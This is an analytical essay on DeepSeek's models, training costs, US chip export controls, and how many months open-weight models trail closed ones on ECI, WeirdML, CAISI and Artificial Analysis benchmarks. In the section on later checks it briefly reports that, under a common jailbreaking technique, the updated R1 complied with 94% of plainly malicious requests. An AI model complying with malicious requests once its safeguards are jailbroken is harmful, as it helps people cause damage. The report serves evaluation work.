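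Comparisons with the "billions" American companies were spending therefore set the cost of one training run against a whole company's budget. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about four to nine times as much as V3, which is a large difference but much smaller than the headlines suggested.

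Nvidia would not necessarily sell fewer chips, either. In the same Fortune newsletter, Jeremy Kahn argued that companies would find many more uses for AI once it was cheap to run, so demand for computing could rise. He saw a different risk for Nvidia, whose advantage over its rivals is smaller in chips for running models than in chips for training them.

### Export controls and the cost trend

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The ban covered Nvidia's H100 from its release. The H800 was legal until the government tightened the rules in October 2023, and the weaker H20 was still legal in January 2025. Some commentators reasoned that if DeepSeek could match o1 despite these restrictions, the controls had failed.

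Amodei replied that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. His argument went as follows.

1. Better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given quality by a factor of about four each year. (He called this a guess.)
2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, so by January 2025 a model of the same quality should have cost three to four times less.
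3. V3 was somewhat weaker than Sonnet, by an amount worth roughly another factor of two in cost.
4. A model like V3 should therefore cost about eight times less than Sonnet, and the actual saving was no bigger than that.

Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3 beat the trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. Amodei gave no exact figure for Sonnet, but "a few $10M's" makes it unlikely that V3 beat the trend by much.

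Amodei also said that if the reports of 50,000 chips were right, DeepSeek had a third to a half as many as the big American companies and was not severely short of them. He thought some of its chips were probably smuggled, while others were types the rules had allowed when DeepSeek bought them. He argued that export controls could never have kept out a few tens of thousands of chips, and that their purpose was to keep China from getting the millions he expected the most capable systems to need in 2026 or 2027.

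Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, gave the most direct reply. He objected in *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"* that Amodei was comparing DeepSeek's published figures with a vague cost and unpublished test results. This matters most for step 3. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the expected saving was only fourfold, and V3 beat the trend as long as Sonnet had cost more than $22 million. The public scores in *DeepSeek-R1* don't settle whether the two models were equally good. V3 trailed Sonnet on GPQA Diamond (59.1% to 65.0%) and SWE-bench Verified (42.0% to 50.8%), but led on Aider Polyglot (49.6% to 45.3%) and, by a much wider margin, on AIME (39.2% to 16.0%).

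Wolf's other objection was that talk of a race between two countries makes little sense when one competitor gives its model away. Anyone in the United States or Europe could download R1 and run it without sending data to China. This is a good argument against treating R1 as a Chinese asset, but a weaker one against the export controls, since China would still need chips to train the next model and serve it to millions of users.

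Amodei's own trend poses a more serious difficulty. If costs fall fourfold a year, a developer with half its rivals' computing power needs about six months to reach their current level, and one with a third needs about nine and a half. This calculation is crude, but it fits his estimate that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. A tenfold shortage would mean a delay of about 20 months. On these assumptions, export controls delay a rival but never shut it out. A Chinese engineer argued similarly in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* that controls may change the pace of AI development but will not stop its spread. Amodei argued that a delay might be enough, because AI systems may soon help build better ones and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

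Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and suggested that the controls might be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei denied that scarcity had driven DeepSeek's innovations. R1 could not settle the disagreement, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s that, according to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed were delivered before US export restrictions took effect. R1's success is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the tighter rules of October 2023.

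### What R1 did show

R1 showed that a competitor could reproduce a new kind of OpenAI model about four months after its release. Amodei accepted this, writing that R1 "essentially replicates" o1. He explained that developers had so far spent little on reinforcement learning, so raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore make good reasoning models. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending on reinforcement learning rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. More than a year later, several Chinese companies were still producing good reasoning models, though these trailed American models by months.

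DeepSeek had also published its method, and others began to use it at once. According to Wolf, developers put several hundred models derived from R1 on Hugging Face within about ten days. The company had started a project, Open-R1, to rebuild the training data, the main part that DeepSeek had kept back. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that by September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model on Hugging Face.

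R1 was cheap to use as well. The chatbot was free, and Kahn thought DeepSeek's models were cheap enough to run that companies could use them for many jobs that had not been worth the expense before. But prices had been falling quickly for closed models too. Amodei pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price.

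### Later checks

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1 in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The 19 benchmarks included private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three from DeepSeek, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. DeepSeek had also lost its price advantage, since one of the American models performed about as well as V3.1 at 35% lower cost on average. The gap in security was even larger. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared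 with 8% for the American models.

CAISI is a government body with a stake in the result. The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced the findings with the words "American AI dominates", and the evaluation came out of a presidential plan for winning the AI competition. CAISI warned that its measurements had "methodological limitations", as MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted. The evaluation also gives only a gap in scores, so it can't show how many months DeepSeek had fallen behind. Still, it is good evidence that R1's near-tie with o1 had not turned into a lasting tie between DeepSeek and the American companies. CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so being well behind the frontier had not put users off.

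DeepSeek released its next big model, V4, on 24 April 2026. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), the policy researcher Chris McGuire called the reaction "more muted" than the one to R1. DeepSeek had helped temper the reaction by stating that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months. McGuire preferred an estimate of seven months, and CAISI's own tests suggested about eight. Two other Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1, were cheaper than V4 and about as good on most public benchmarks.

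V4 was also a better test of the export controls than R1 had been. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro, the larger version, to most customers, which supports Amodei's view that the controls would matter more as AI needed more computing power. But US officials said that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips of a banned type, which would mean that the controls were being evaded. McGuire argued that closing the loopholes would extend the American lead from months to years.

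Investors stayed calm about V4 because a strong, cheap Chinese model no longer surprised them. By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4's lag was no shorter than R1's had been. The calm lasted until July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the claim that China had erased the US lead.

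## The wait for an open model as good as o3

OpenAI announced o3, a better model than DeepSeek's R1, on 20 December 2024, before R1 came out in January 2025. It released o3 to customers on 16 April 2025. No open-weight model scored higher than o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) until the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, 286 days after o3's release and 403 days after its announcement. R1 had come out only 130 days after o1-preview.

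The 286-day figure depends on very small differences between index scores. The contrast with R1 is also partly unfair, because R1 did not match the full o1 on the index.

### The open releases after o3

The scores below come from a table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of models up to 28 May 2026. The table gives each model a score and a range of plausible values. o3 has a score of 147.27, with a range of 144.2 to 154.3.

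| Open model | Developer | Weights released | Days after o3's release | ECI | Range | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 86 before | 139.86 | 137.4–145.2 | −7.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 29 April 2025 | 13 | 139.73 | 136.0–145.2 | −7.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 42 | 142.19 | 139.2–148.2 | −5.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | 100 | 145.81 | 142.3–153.0 | −1.46 |
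| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 November 2025 | 204 | 145.60 | 142.4–152.1 | −1.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | 229 | 146.46 | 143.3–152.5 | −0.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January 2026 | 286 | 148.22 | 145.1–154.6 | +0.95 |

The non-profit evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. By that rule, o3 could handle tasks nearly three times as long as R1 could, while the July Qwen3's time horizon was only about 20% shorter than o3's.

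Alibaba's first Qwen3 model, released in April, was level with R1 and did not raise the open record. The July version came in two models of the same size. The one that reasons at length before answering scored 145.81 and the one that answers directly scored 139.11, so almost all of Alibaba's progress on the index came from the reasoning model. The difference was similar at Moonshot, whose chat model Kimi K2 scored 140.60 in July and whose Kimi K2 Thinking scored five points more in November.

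After the July Qwen3, the open record did not rise for 129 days. Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly below the July Qwen3, and DeepSeek-V3.2 then beat that Qwen3 score by less than a point. The July Qwen3 was also the top open model on a second index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 6 August that index had Qwen3 at 64 points and the May R1 at 59 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Could an earlier model have matched o3?

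No other open model that Epoch AI scored in this period came closer to o3 than DeepSeek-V3.2. An experimental version of V3.2, released in September, scored 145.19, and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 scored 144.61 in December. The American open models scored lower, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 140.79 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 133.13.

The table also lists several open models without a score, because they had too few benchmark results. Three of them are worth checking:

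- **GLM-4.5** (August 2025) almost certainly did not match o3, since its successors GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 both scored lower than o3.
- **MiniMax-M2** (October 2025) probably did not either. The same company's later M2.5, from February 2026, beat o3 by only 0.17 points.
- **DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale** is the real doubt. DeepSeek released this variant on the same day as V3.2, and it needed to score less than one point more than V3.2 to match o3. If it did, the lag was 229 days.

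Zhipu's GLM-5, released two weeks after Kimi K2.5, scored 146.62, below o3. Its successor, GLM-5.1, scored 149.94 and was the first open model to beat o3 by more than one point. It came out on 7 April 2026, 356 days after o3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 followed on 20 April with 151.60.

A small error in the scores would therefore change the lag a lot. If the July Qwen3 had scored 1.5 points higher, the lag would be 100 days. If Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 had each scored one point lower, it would be 356 days. The index is not precise enough to show which lag is right, because each model's range is about ten points wide and o3's score falls inside the range of every model in the table from the May R1 onwards. Epoch AI's published lags allow for this uncertainty, so its method would probably date the match earlier than January 2026.

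The scores themselves also move. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the index uses continuously updated data, and each new set of results changes the estimates for old models too. The scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025 were lower than those in the May 2026 table:

| Model | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 134.62 | 135.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 137.97 | 139.86 |
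| DeepSeek-R1, May update | 139.63 | 142.19 |
| o1 (high effort in October) | 140.56 | 142.83 |
| o3 (high effort in October) | 144.16 | 147.27 |

GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so o3's gap to GPT-5 shrank from almost six points to less than three, although neither model had changed. The October table had no score for the July Qwen3 reasoning model, and Epoch AI warned at the time that the open models probably looked further behind than they were because test results were missing.

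Scores have changed again since May. The two models that OpenAI released on 23 April 2026 scored 159.35 and 158.22 in the May table, and 162 and 159 in a later list, Epoch AI's *Models*. Epoch AI has also changed how it estimates uncertainty. It used to refit the index on random resamples of the data, and now uses a Bayesian model that calculates a probability distribution for each model's ability. Kimi K2.5's lead of 0.95 points over o3 is smaller than several of these revisions, so the 286-day figure applies to the May 2026 table and may change in the next one.

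### Whether R1 had matched o1

In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 tied with o1 on four of five benchmarks. On the index, which draws on many more tests, R1 was about two and a half points behind o1 in the October 2025 table and three points behind in the May 2026 table. The May 2025 update of R1 came within 0.64 points of o1, and the July 2025 Qwen3 was the first open model to score higher than o1.

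The same procedure gives a wait for each of the closed models that mattered here:

| Closed model | ECI | Released | First open model with a higher score | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 135.97 | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| o1 | 142.83 | 17 December 2024 (API) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 220 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | 145.07 | 25 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 122 days |
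| o3 | 147.27 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 days |

Counted from o1's release in ChatGPT on 5 December, the second wait was 232 days.

R1 matched o1-preview and came close enough to o1 that a user doing school mathematics or contest programming would have noticed little difference. The index ranges for R1 and o1 overlap, so they do not prove that o1 was better. But the best estimate is that open models took more than seven months, rather than one, to match the full o1 across many kinds of task.

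The row for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship model at the time, shows how much these figures depend on luck. Google released it three weeks before OpenAI released o3, and it scored about two points lower. The July Qwen3 scored between the two, so open models took four months to match Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than nine to match o3.

Kimi K2.5's lag is much shorter when measured from the first closed model to match or beat its score of 148.22. That model was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, which gives a release-day lag of 173 days.

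### WeirdML

WeirdML, a benchmark by Håvard Tveit Ihle, tests whether a language model can do machine-learning research on unfamiliar data. The open models of 2025 did worse on it than one would expect from their index scores.

Each task gives the model a description of a dataset and some example code, and the model must write a program that trains a small neural network or uses another learning method to make predictions. According to *WeirdML*, the benchmark's website, an automated system runs the program on one older graphics chip with 12 gigabytes of memory and stops it after two minutes. The system returns the program's output and its accuracy on the test data so the model can revise its work. The model gets five submissions, and the best one counts. Ihle normally repeats each task at least five times, because the same model's results vary widely, and averages the results over all tasks.

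Six of the tasks are public:

- Two tasks ask for the shape (such as a star or a square) hidden in 512 points, many of which are noise. In the easy version the shape always has the same size and position, and in the hard version it does not.
- Two tasks ask the program to put nine shuffled pieces of an image back in order. The easy version uses centred pictures of clothes, so that a piece often gives away its own position.
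- One task asks for the winner of a chess game between beginners, given the list of moves. The benchmark deletes the last move in half of the games, so that the program can't simply learn that whoever moved last usually won.
- One task asks the program to recognise handwritten digits from 26 labelled examples and almost 16,000 unlabelled ones.

Ihle has published only the names of the newer tasks, so developers could not have trained their models on them. Standard recipes also tend to fail, because the programs have little data and little time. In the hard shapes task, for example, a program that learns where points usually lie does no better than chance, so the model has to find a way to compare the points with each other.

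*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared open and closed models on 19 of these tasks in the summer of 2025. By its account, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to reach the level of GPT-4, and R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, did not catch up with the closed ones. The May version of R1 came closer to o1 but did not match it. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek but did not surpass it. Eleven months after o1-preview, open models had still not caught up with "the o1 advance". The post concluded that the gap was not shrinking, but called this tentative because it had so little data.

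The eleven months are counted from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Counted from the release of the full o1, the wait was about eight months. With either start date, WeirdML's results conflict with the index if the Qwen3 in the comparison was the July reasoning version, because that version scores three points higher than o1 on the index. On the curve that Epoch AI fits to WeirdML, a three-point lead should correspond to about six percentage points of accuracy.

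WeirdML and the index can disagree because WeirdML is only one of the index's many benchmarks, and a model can do better on the others. The disagreement suggests that the open models gained more on well-known tests than on new problems. Epoch AI accepts that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that its index may therefore understate how far behind they are.

Closed models kept improving on WeirdML after o1. OpenAI's GPT-5.3, from early 2026, had reached 79.3% by the time Ihle described a score of 43.2% as comparable to o1's.

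### CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, published the results on 12 December and updated them in January. It found that the model was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, released in August. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
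|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
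| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

GPT-5, released three months before Kimi K2 Thinking, beat it on seven of the eight tests. Kimi led by 1.3 points on the other, one of the mathematics contests. The largest gap was on Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 33.5 points higher. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, was behind Kimi in mathematics and science but well ahead of it in software engineering and cybersecurity, which require a model to carry out a long series of steps on a computer.

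CAISI did not include o3 in its tests, so its results can't show when an open model matched o3. They do support the view that Kimi K2 Thinking still trailed the frontier. They also show a smaller gain over V3.1 than the index does. Kimi led V3.1 by an average of about four percentage points across CAISI's eight tests, but its lead of almost seven points on the index should produce a larger difference on most tests. The index's score for V3.1 is unusually uncertain, with a range from 136 to almost 151, so the index probably underrates V3.1.

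CAISI measured the original R1 at 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about half the 49.2% that DeepSeek had reported. The two ran the test differently, so the gap doesn't show that DeepSeek's figure was false. But it calls for caution about R1's tie with o1 on this benchmark, which rested on figures from two different testers.

CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking had attracted few users, with only a tenth as many downloads a month after release as R1 had at the same age. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in CAISI's test questions when it was asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. The May version of R1 agreed with about as many in Chinese.

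### Why the second wait was longer

The original comparison is between the 130 days from o1-preview to R1 and the 286 days from o3 to Kimi K2.5. The best-supported explanation for part of this difference is that the comparison used o1-preview instead of the full o1, which open models took 220 days to match on the index. R1 seemed to match OpenAI's best reasoning model quickly mainly because of its results in mathematics and contest programming.

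Open developers also had further to go, judging by the index. The best open model that Epoch AI had scored before R1 was DeepSeek-V3, less than three points behind o1-preview. When OpenAI released o3, the best open model was R1, more than seven points behind. Within 25 days of releasing V3, DeepSeek had gained almost seven points with R1 by adding reasoning training to a base model it had already built, a jump that a developer can make only once. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

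Some evidence suggests that later gains required more computing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 6% more arithmetic operations to train R1 than V3, and that Moonshot used about 40% more to train Kimi K2 Thinking than Kimi K2. R1 gained 6.7 index points over V3, while Kimi K2 Thinking gained 5.0 over Kimi K2. This fits Amodei's prediction that reinforcement learning would soon become much more expensive. However, two pairs of models are a small sample, and some of the extra computing may have gone into other kinds of training.

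A shortage of computing power may also have slowed open developers, but the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about eleven times as many, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. It has no estimate for o3, so it is unknown how much of the delay in matching o3 came from a shortage of computing power. xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5, even though Epoch AI estimates, also speculatively, that it took 86 times as much computing. Open developers could evidently reach o3's level with far less computing than some closed developers used, given another six months to find better methods.

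Chance also affected the length of the wait. For the last 186 days, the best open model was within 1.5 points of o3, so the date of the match depended on when a few companies happened to release their next model. The 2025 WeirdML post predicted that DeepSeek's next reasoning model, R2, would be an important test of whether open models were catching up. DeepSeek updated R1 and its V3 series instead, and Epoch AI's table, which runs to May 2026, does not list R2. Any explanation of DeepSeek's choice would be a guess.

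Another guess is that o3 relied on methods that were harder to work out than o1's. Competitors had OpenAI's hints and published research to help them reproduce o1. If o3 needed something new, open developers would have had to discover it themselves, which would explain a longer wait. But OpenAI has not described o3's training in enough detail for anyone to check this, and open models' scores rose steadily from R1 to the July Qwen3, which suggests developers were not waiting for a missing idea.

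## Why estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro ran from two to eight months

DeepSeek V4 Pro was released on 24 April 2026. An analysis of the Artificial Analysis index put it 2.2 months behind closed models, DeepSeek itself said three to six months, and CAISI said about eight. Most of the difference comes from three CAISI tests that neither DeepSeek nor Artificial Analysis used. On CAISI's other six tests, V4 Pro was level with a closed model less than three months older.

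| Estimate | Closed models used for comparison | Their release dates | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, from the Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek, on reasoning tests | Better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | November 2025 to March 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | About 8 months |

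Epoch AI had not given V4 Pro an index score by the end of May 2026. It put the average lag for the best open models of early 2026 at four months, or six under a stricter rule for deciding when an open model has caught up.

DeepSeek called the April release a preview, and all these estimates are for that version. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) describes a newer build that appeared on 13 August.

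### Two months on the Artificial Analysis index

The shortest estimate is a release-day lag that yaroslavvb calculated from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. V4 Pro scored 44, and the first closed model to score at least that high was Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 66 days earlier. That was the smallest lag among the 23 open models that had set a new open record on the index.

Sonnet 4.6 is the earliest match only if every closed model before it scored lower than V4 Pro or had no score. That includes Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 12 days before Sonnet 4.6 and scored well above V4 Pro in CAISI's tests. The lag would have been 2.6 months if Opus 4.6 had reached 44, and 4.4 months if OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December had done so.

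The index also changed after V4 Pro came out. On launch day, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points on version 4.0 of the index. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced three of the tests with harder versions, dropped a saturated one and gave more weight to multi-step tasks that use tools. The April scores below come from its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the June scores from its announcement of version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

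| Model | Version 4.0, April | Version 4.1, June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 54 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 52 | 44 |

In April V4 Pro was two points behind Kimi K2.6, and in June it was one point ahead. Its gap with GPT-5.5 grew from 8 points to 11, while its gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro shrank from 5 to 2. The 2.2-month estimate is therefore specific to one mix of tests. GDPval-AA has the largest weight in that mix, 20%. In this test, models produce the kind of documents and spreadsheets office workers make, and other models judge the results. V4 Pro led all open models on the April version.

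Version 4.1 has no puzzles like ARC-AGI-2 and no test of hacking skills. CAISI measured both, and V4 Pro did badly on them. Version 4.1 also doesn't reflect V4 Pro's strength in contest mathematics and programming. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis removed AIME 2025 and the programming test LiveCodeBench when it built version 4.0.

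Even so, its individual results show wide gaps on hard tasks, which can't be seen in a single index number. In April the three best open models, including V4 Pro, scored 4–12% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%. On TerminalBench Hard, which requires work in a computer's command line, they scored 43–46% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%.

### Three to six months by DeepSeek's own account

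In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". It made this judgement without a formula, based on reasoning tests in which V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On 24 April, GPT-5.2 was 4.4 months old, Gemini 3 Pro 5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.1 and GPT-5.4 1.6. If V4 Pro's level lay between the older pair and the newer pair, closed models had reached it between two and five months earlier, so DeepSeek's range was a little more cautious than it needed to be. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the day before V4 Pro, too late for DeepSeek's comparison. GPT-5.5 widened the score gap on release day but did not lengthen the lag.

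The table shows some of DeepSeek's scores, which are percentages except for the Codeforces rating. SimpleQA-Verified is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and Apex is a set of very hard mathematics problems.

| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating | 3,206 | – | 3,168 | 3,052 |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.5 | 88.8 | – | 91.7 |
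| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.7 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| Apex | 38.3 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 57.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 |

Across the whole table, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 tests where both have scores. It beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 17 and tied on one. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's data as putting V4 Pro about level with both models, which were roughly two months old. DeepSeek's own interpretation was less favorable to V4 Pro.

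DeepSeek's three-to-six-month estimate covers only reasoning. For agent work, where a model uses tools over many steps, DeepSeek reported that in an internal evaluation V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 6.8 months old, and approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was 5.0 months old. This suggests a lag of five to seven months for agent work, somewhat longer than the estimate for reasoning. Chris McGuire's comment for the Council on Foreign Relations quoted the three to six months as DeepSeek's view of the whole model.

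### Eight months in CAISI's tests

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and gave each model a single ability score by fitting the simplest item response model to the results on individual tasks. The fit also includes results from older benchmarks, 16 in all across 35 models, which link the current models to earlier ones such as GPT-5.

CAISI gave the five domains equal weight, and the benchmarks within each domain equal weight, so that a benchmark with 500 tasks would not swamp one with 30. The weights below follow from that rule if only the nine benchmarks that V4 Pro took are counted.

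| Domain | Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | V4 Pro behind GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% | 39 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 10% | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 10% | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 79% | 63% | – | 46% | 33 |
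| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 10% | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 3 |
| **Ability score** | | | **1,260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **749 ± 46** | **800 ± 28** | **460** |

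CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program. In PortBench, a private test built by CAISI, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and is scored by the share of hidden checks the new version passes. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used the ARC Prize Foundation's unpublished puzzles.

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 points on those three tests and by 4 points on the other six. The comparison with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 78 days before V4 Pro, is more informative.

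| Average score | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests: mathematics, science and SWE-bench Verified | 91.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 | 76.0% | 56.3% | 40.7% |

CAISI's data agree with DeepSeek's on the six tests, where V4 Pro was as good as Opus 4.6. That points to a lag of under three months. On the other three tests, Opus 4.6 was almost 16 points ahead. The dispute between the two- and eight-month figures is therefore largely about how much weight to give those three tests, which make up half the total in CAISI's table.

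Part of the contrast is arithmetic. Four of the six tests, the three in mathematics and GPQA Diamond, are nearly saturated, so even a much stronger model can gain only a few points there. But on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, GPT-5.5 had about 20 points left to gain and was only 7 and 5 points ahead of V4 Pro. Errors in the questions may limit what any model can score, and GPT-5.5's advantage may also be smaller in these fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, adds error margins of about three points to both models' FrontierScience scores, so that gap could be due to chance. The PortBench gap is too large to be due to chance, with error margins of 5.4 points for V4 Pro and 2.6 for GPT-5.5.

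The ability scores differ by 460 points. On CAISI's scale 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so the ratio is

10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, with error margins of about 11 to 18 times. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 20% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 78% chance.

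Those odds apply to each task, and the difference in a test's overall score looks smaller because the test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves 93% of the easy half of a test and 7% of the hard half, for an average of 50%. Multiplying its odds by 14 raises the easy half to more than 99% and the hard half to 50%, so GPT-5.5 would average about 75%. A 14-fold advantage in odds on each task can therefore produce a 25-point difference in score, the same order of magnitude as the gaps on CAISI's three hardest tests.

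To estimate the gap in months, CAISI compared V4 Pro with older American models and found it similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 260 days earlier. CAISI also fitted straight lines to the abilities of the best American and Chinese models over time and found that the American line led by roughly eight months. Although this compares countries, for V4 Pro it is also a comparison with closed models, because the leading American models were all closed.

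GPT-5 is not in the score table, but CAISI had tested it the previous autumn alongside Kimi K2 Thinking. V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on all four tests in both evaluations: 74% to 63% on SWE-bench Verified, 90% to 87% on GPQA, 96% to 92% on SMT 2025 and 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME. Unless CAISI's set-up changed between the evaluations, the tests that lower V4 Pro's overall result to GPT-5's level must be among the others.

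### Four or six months by Epoch AI's rule

Epoch AI measured the lag of the best open model on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI did the following:

1. It found the open model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. It compared that model with each model that had held the overall record.
3. It looked for the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open model.
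4. It counted the days since then.

The average over the 148 days was four months.

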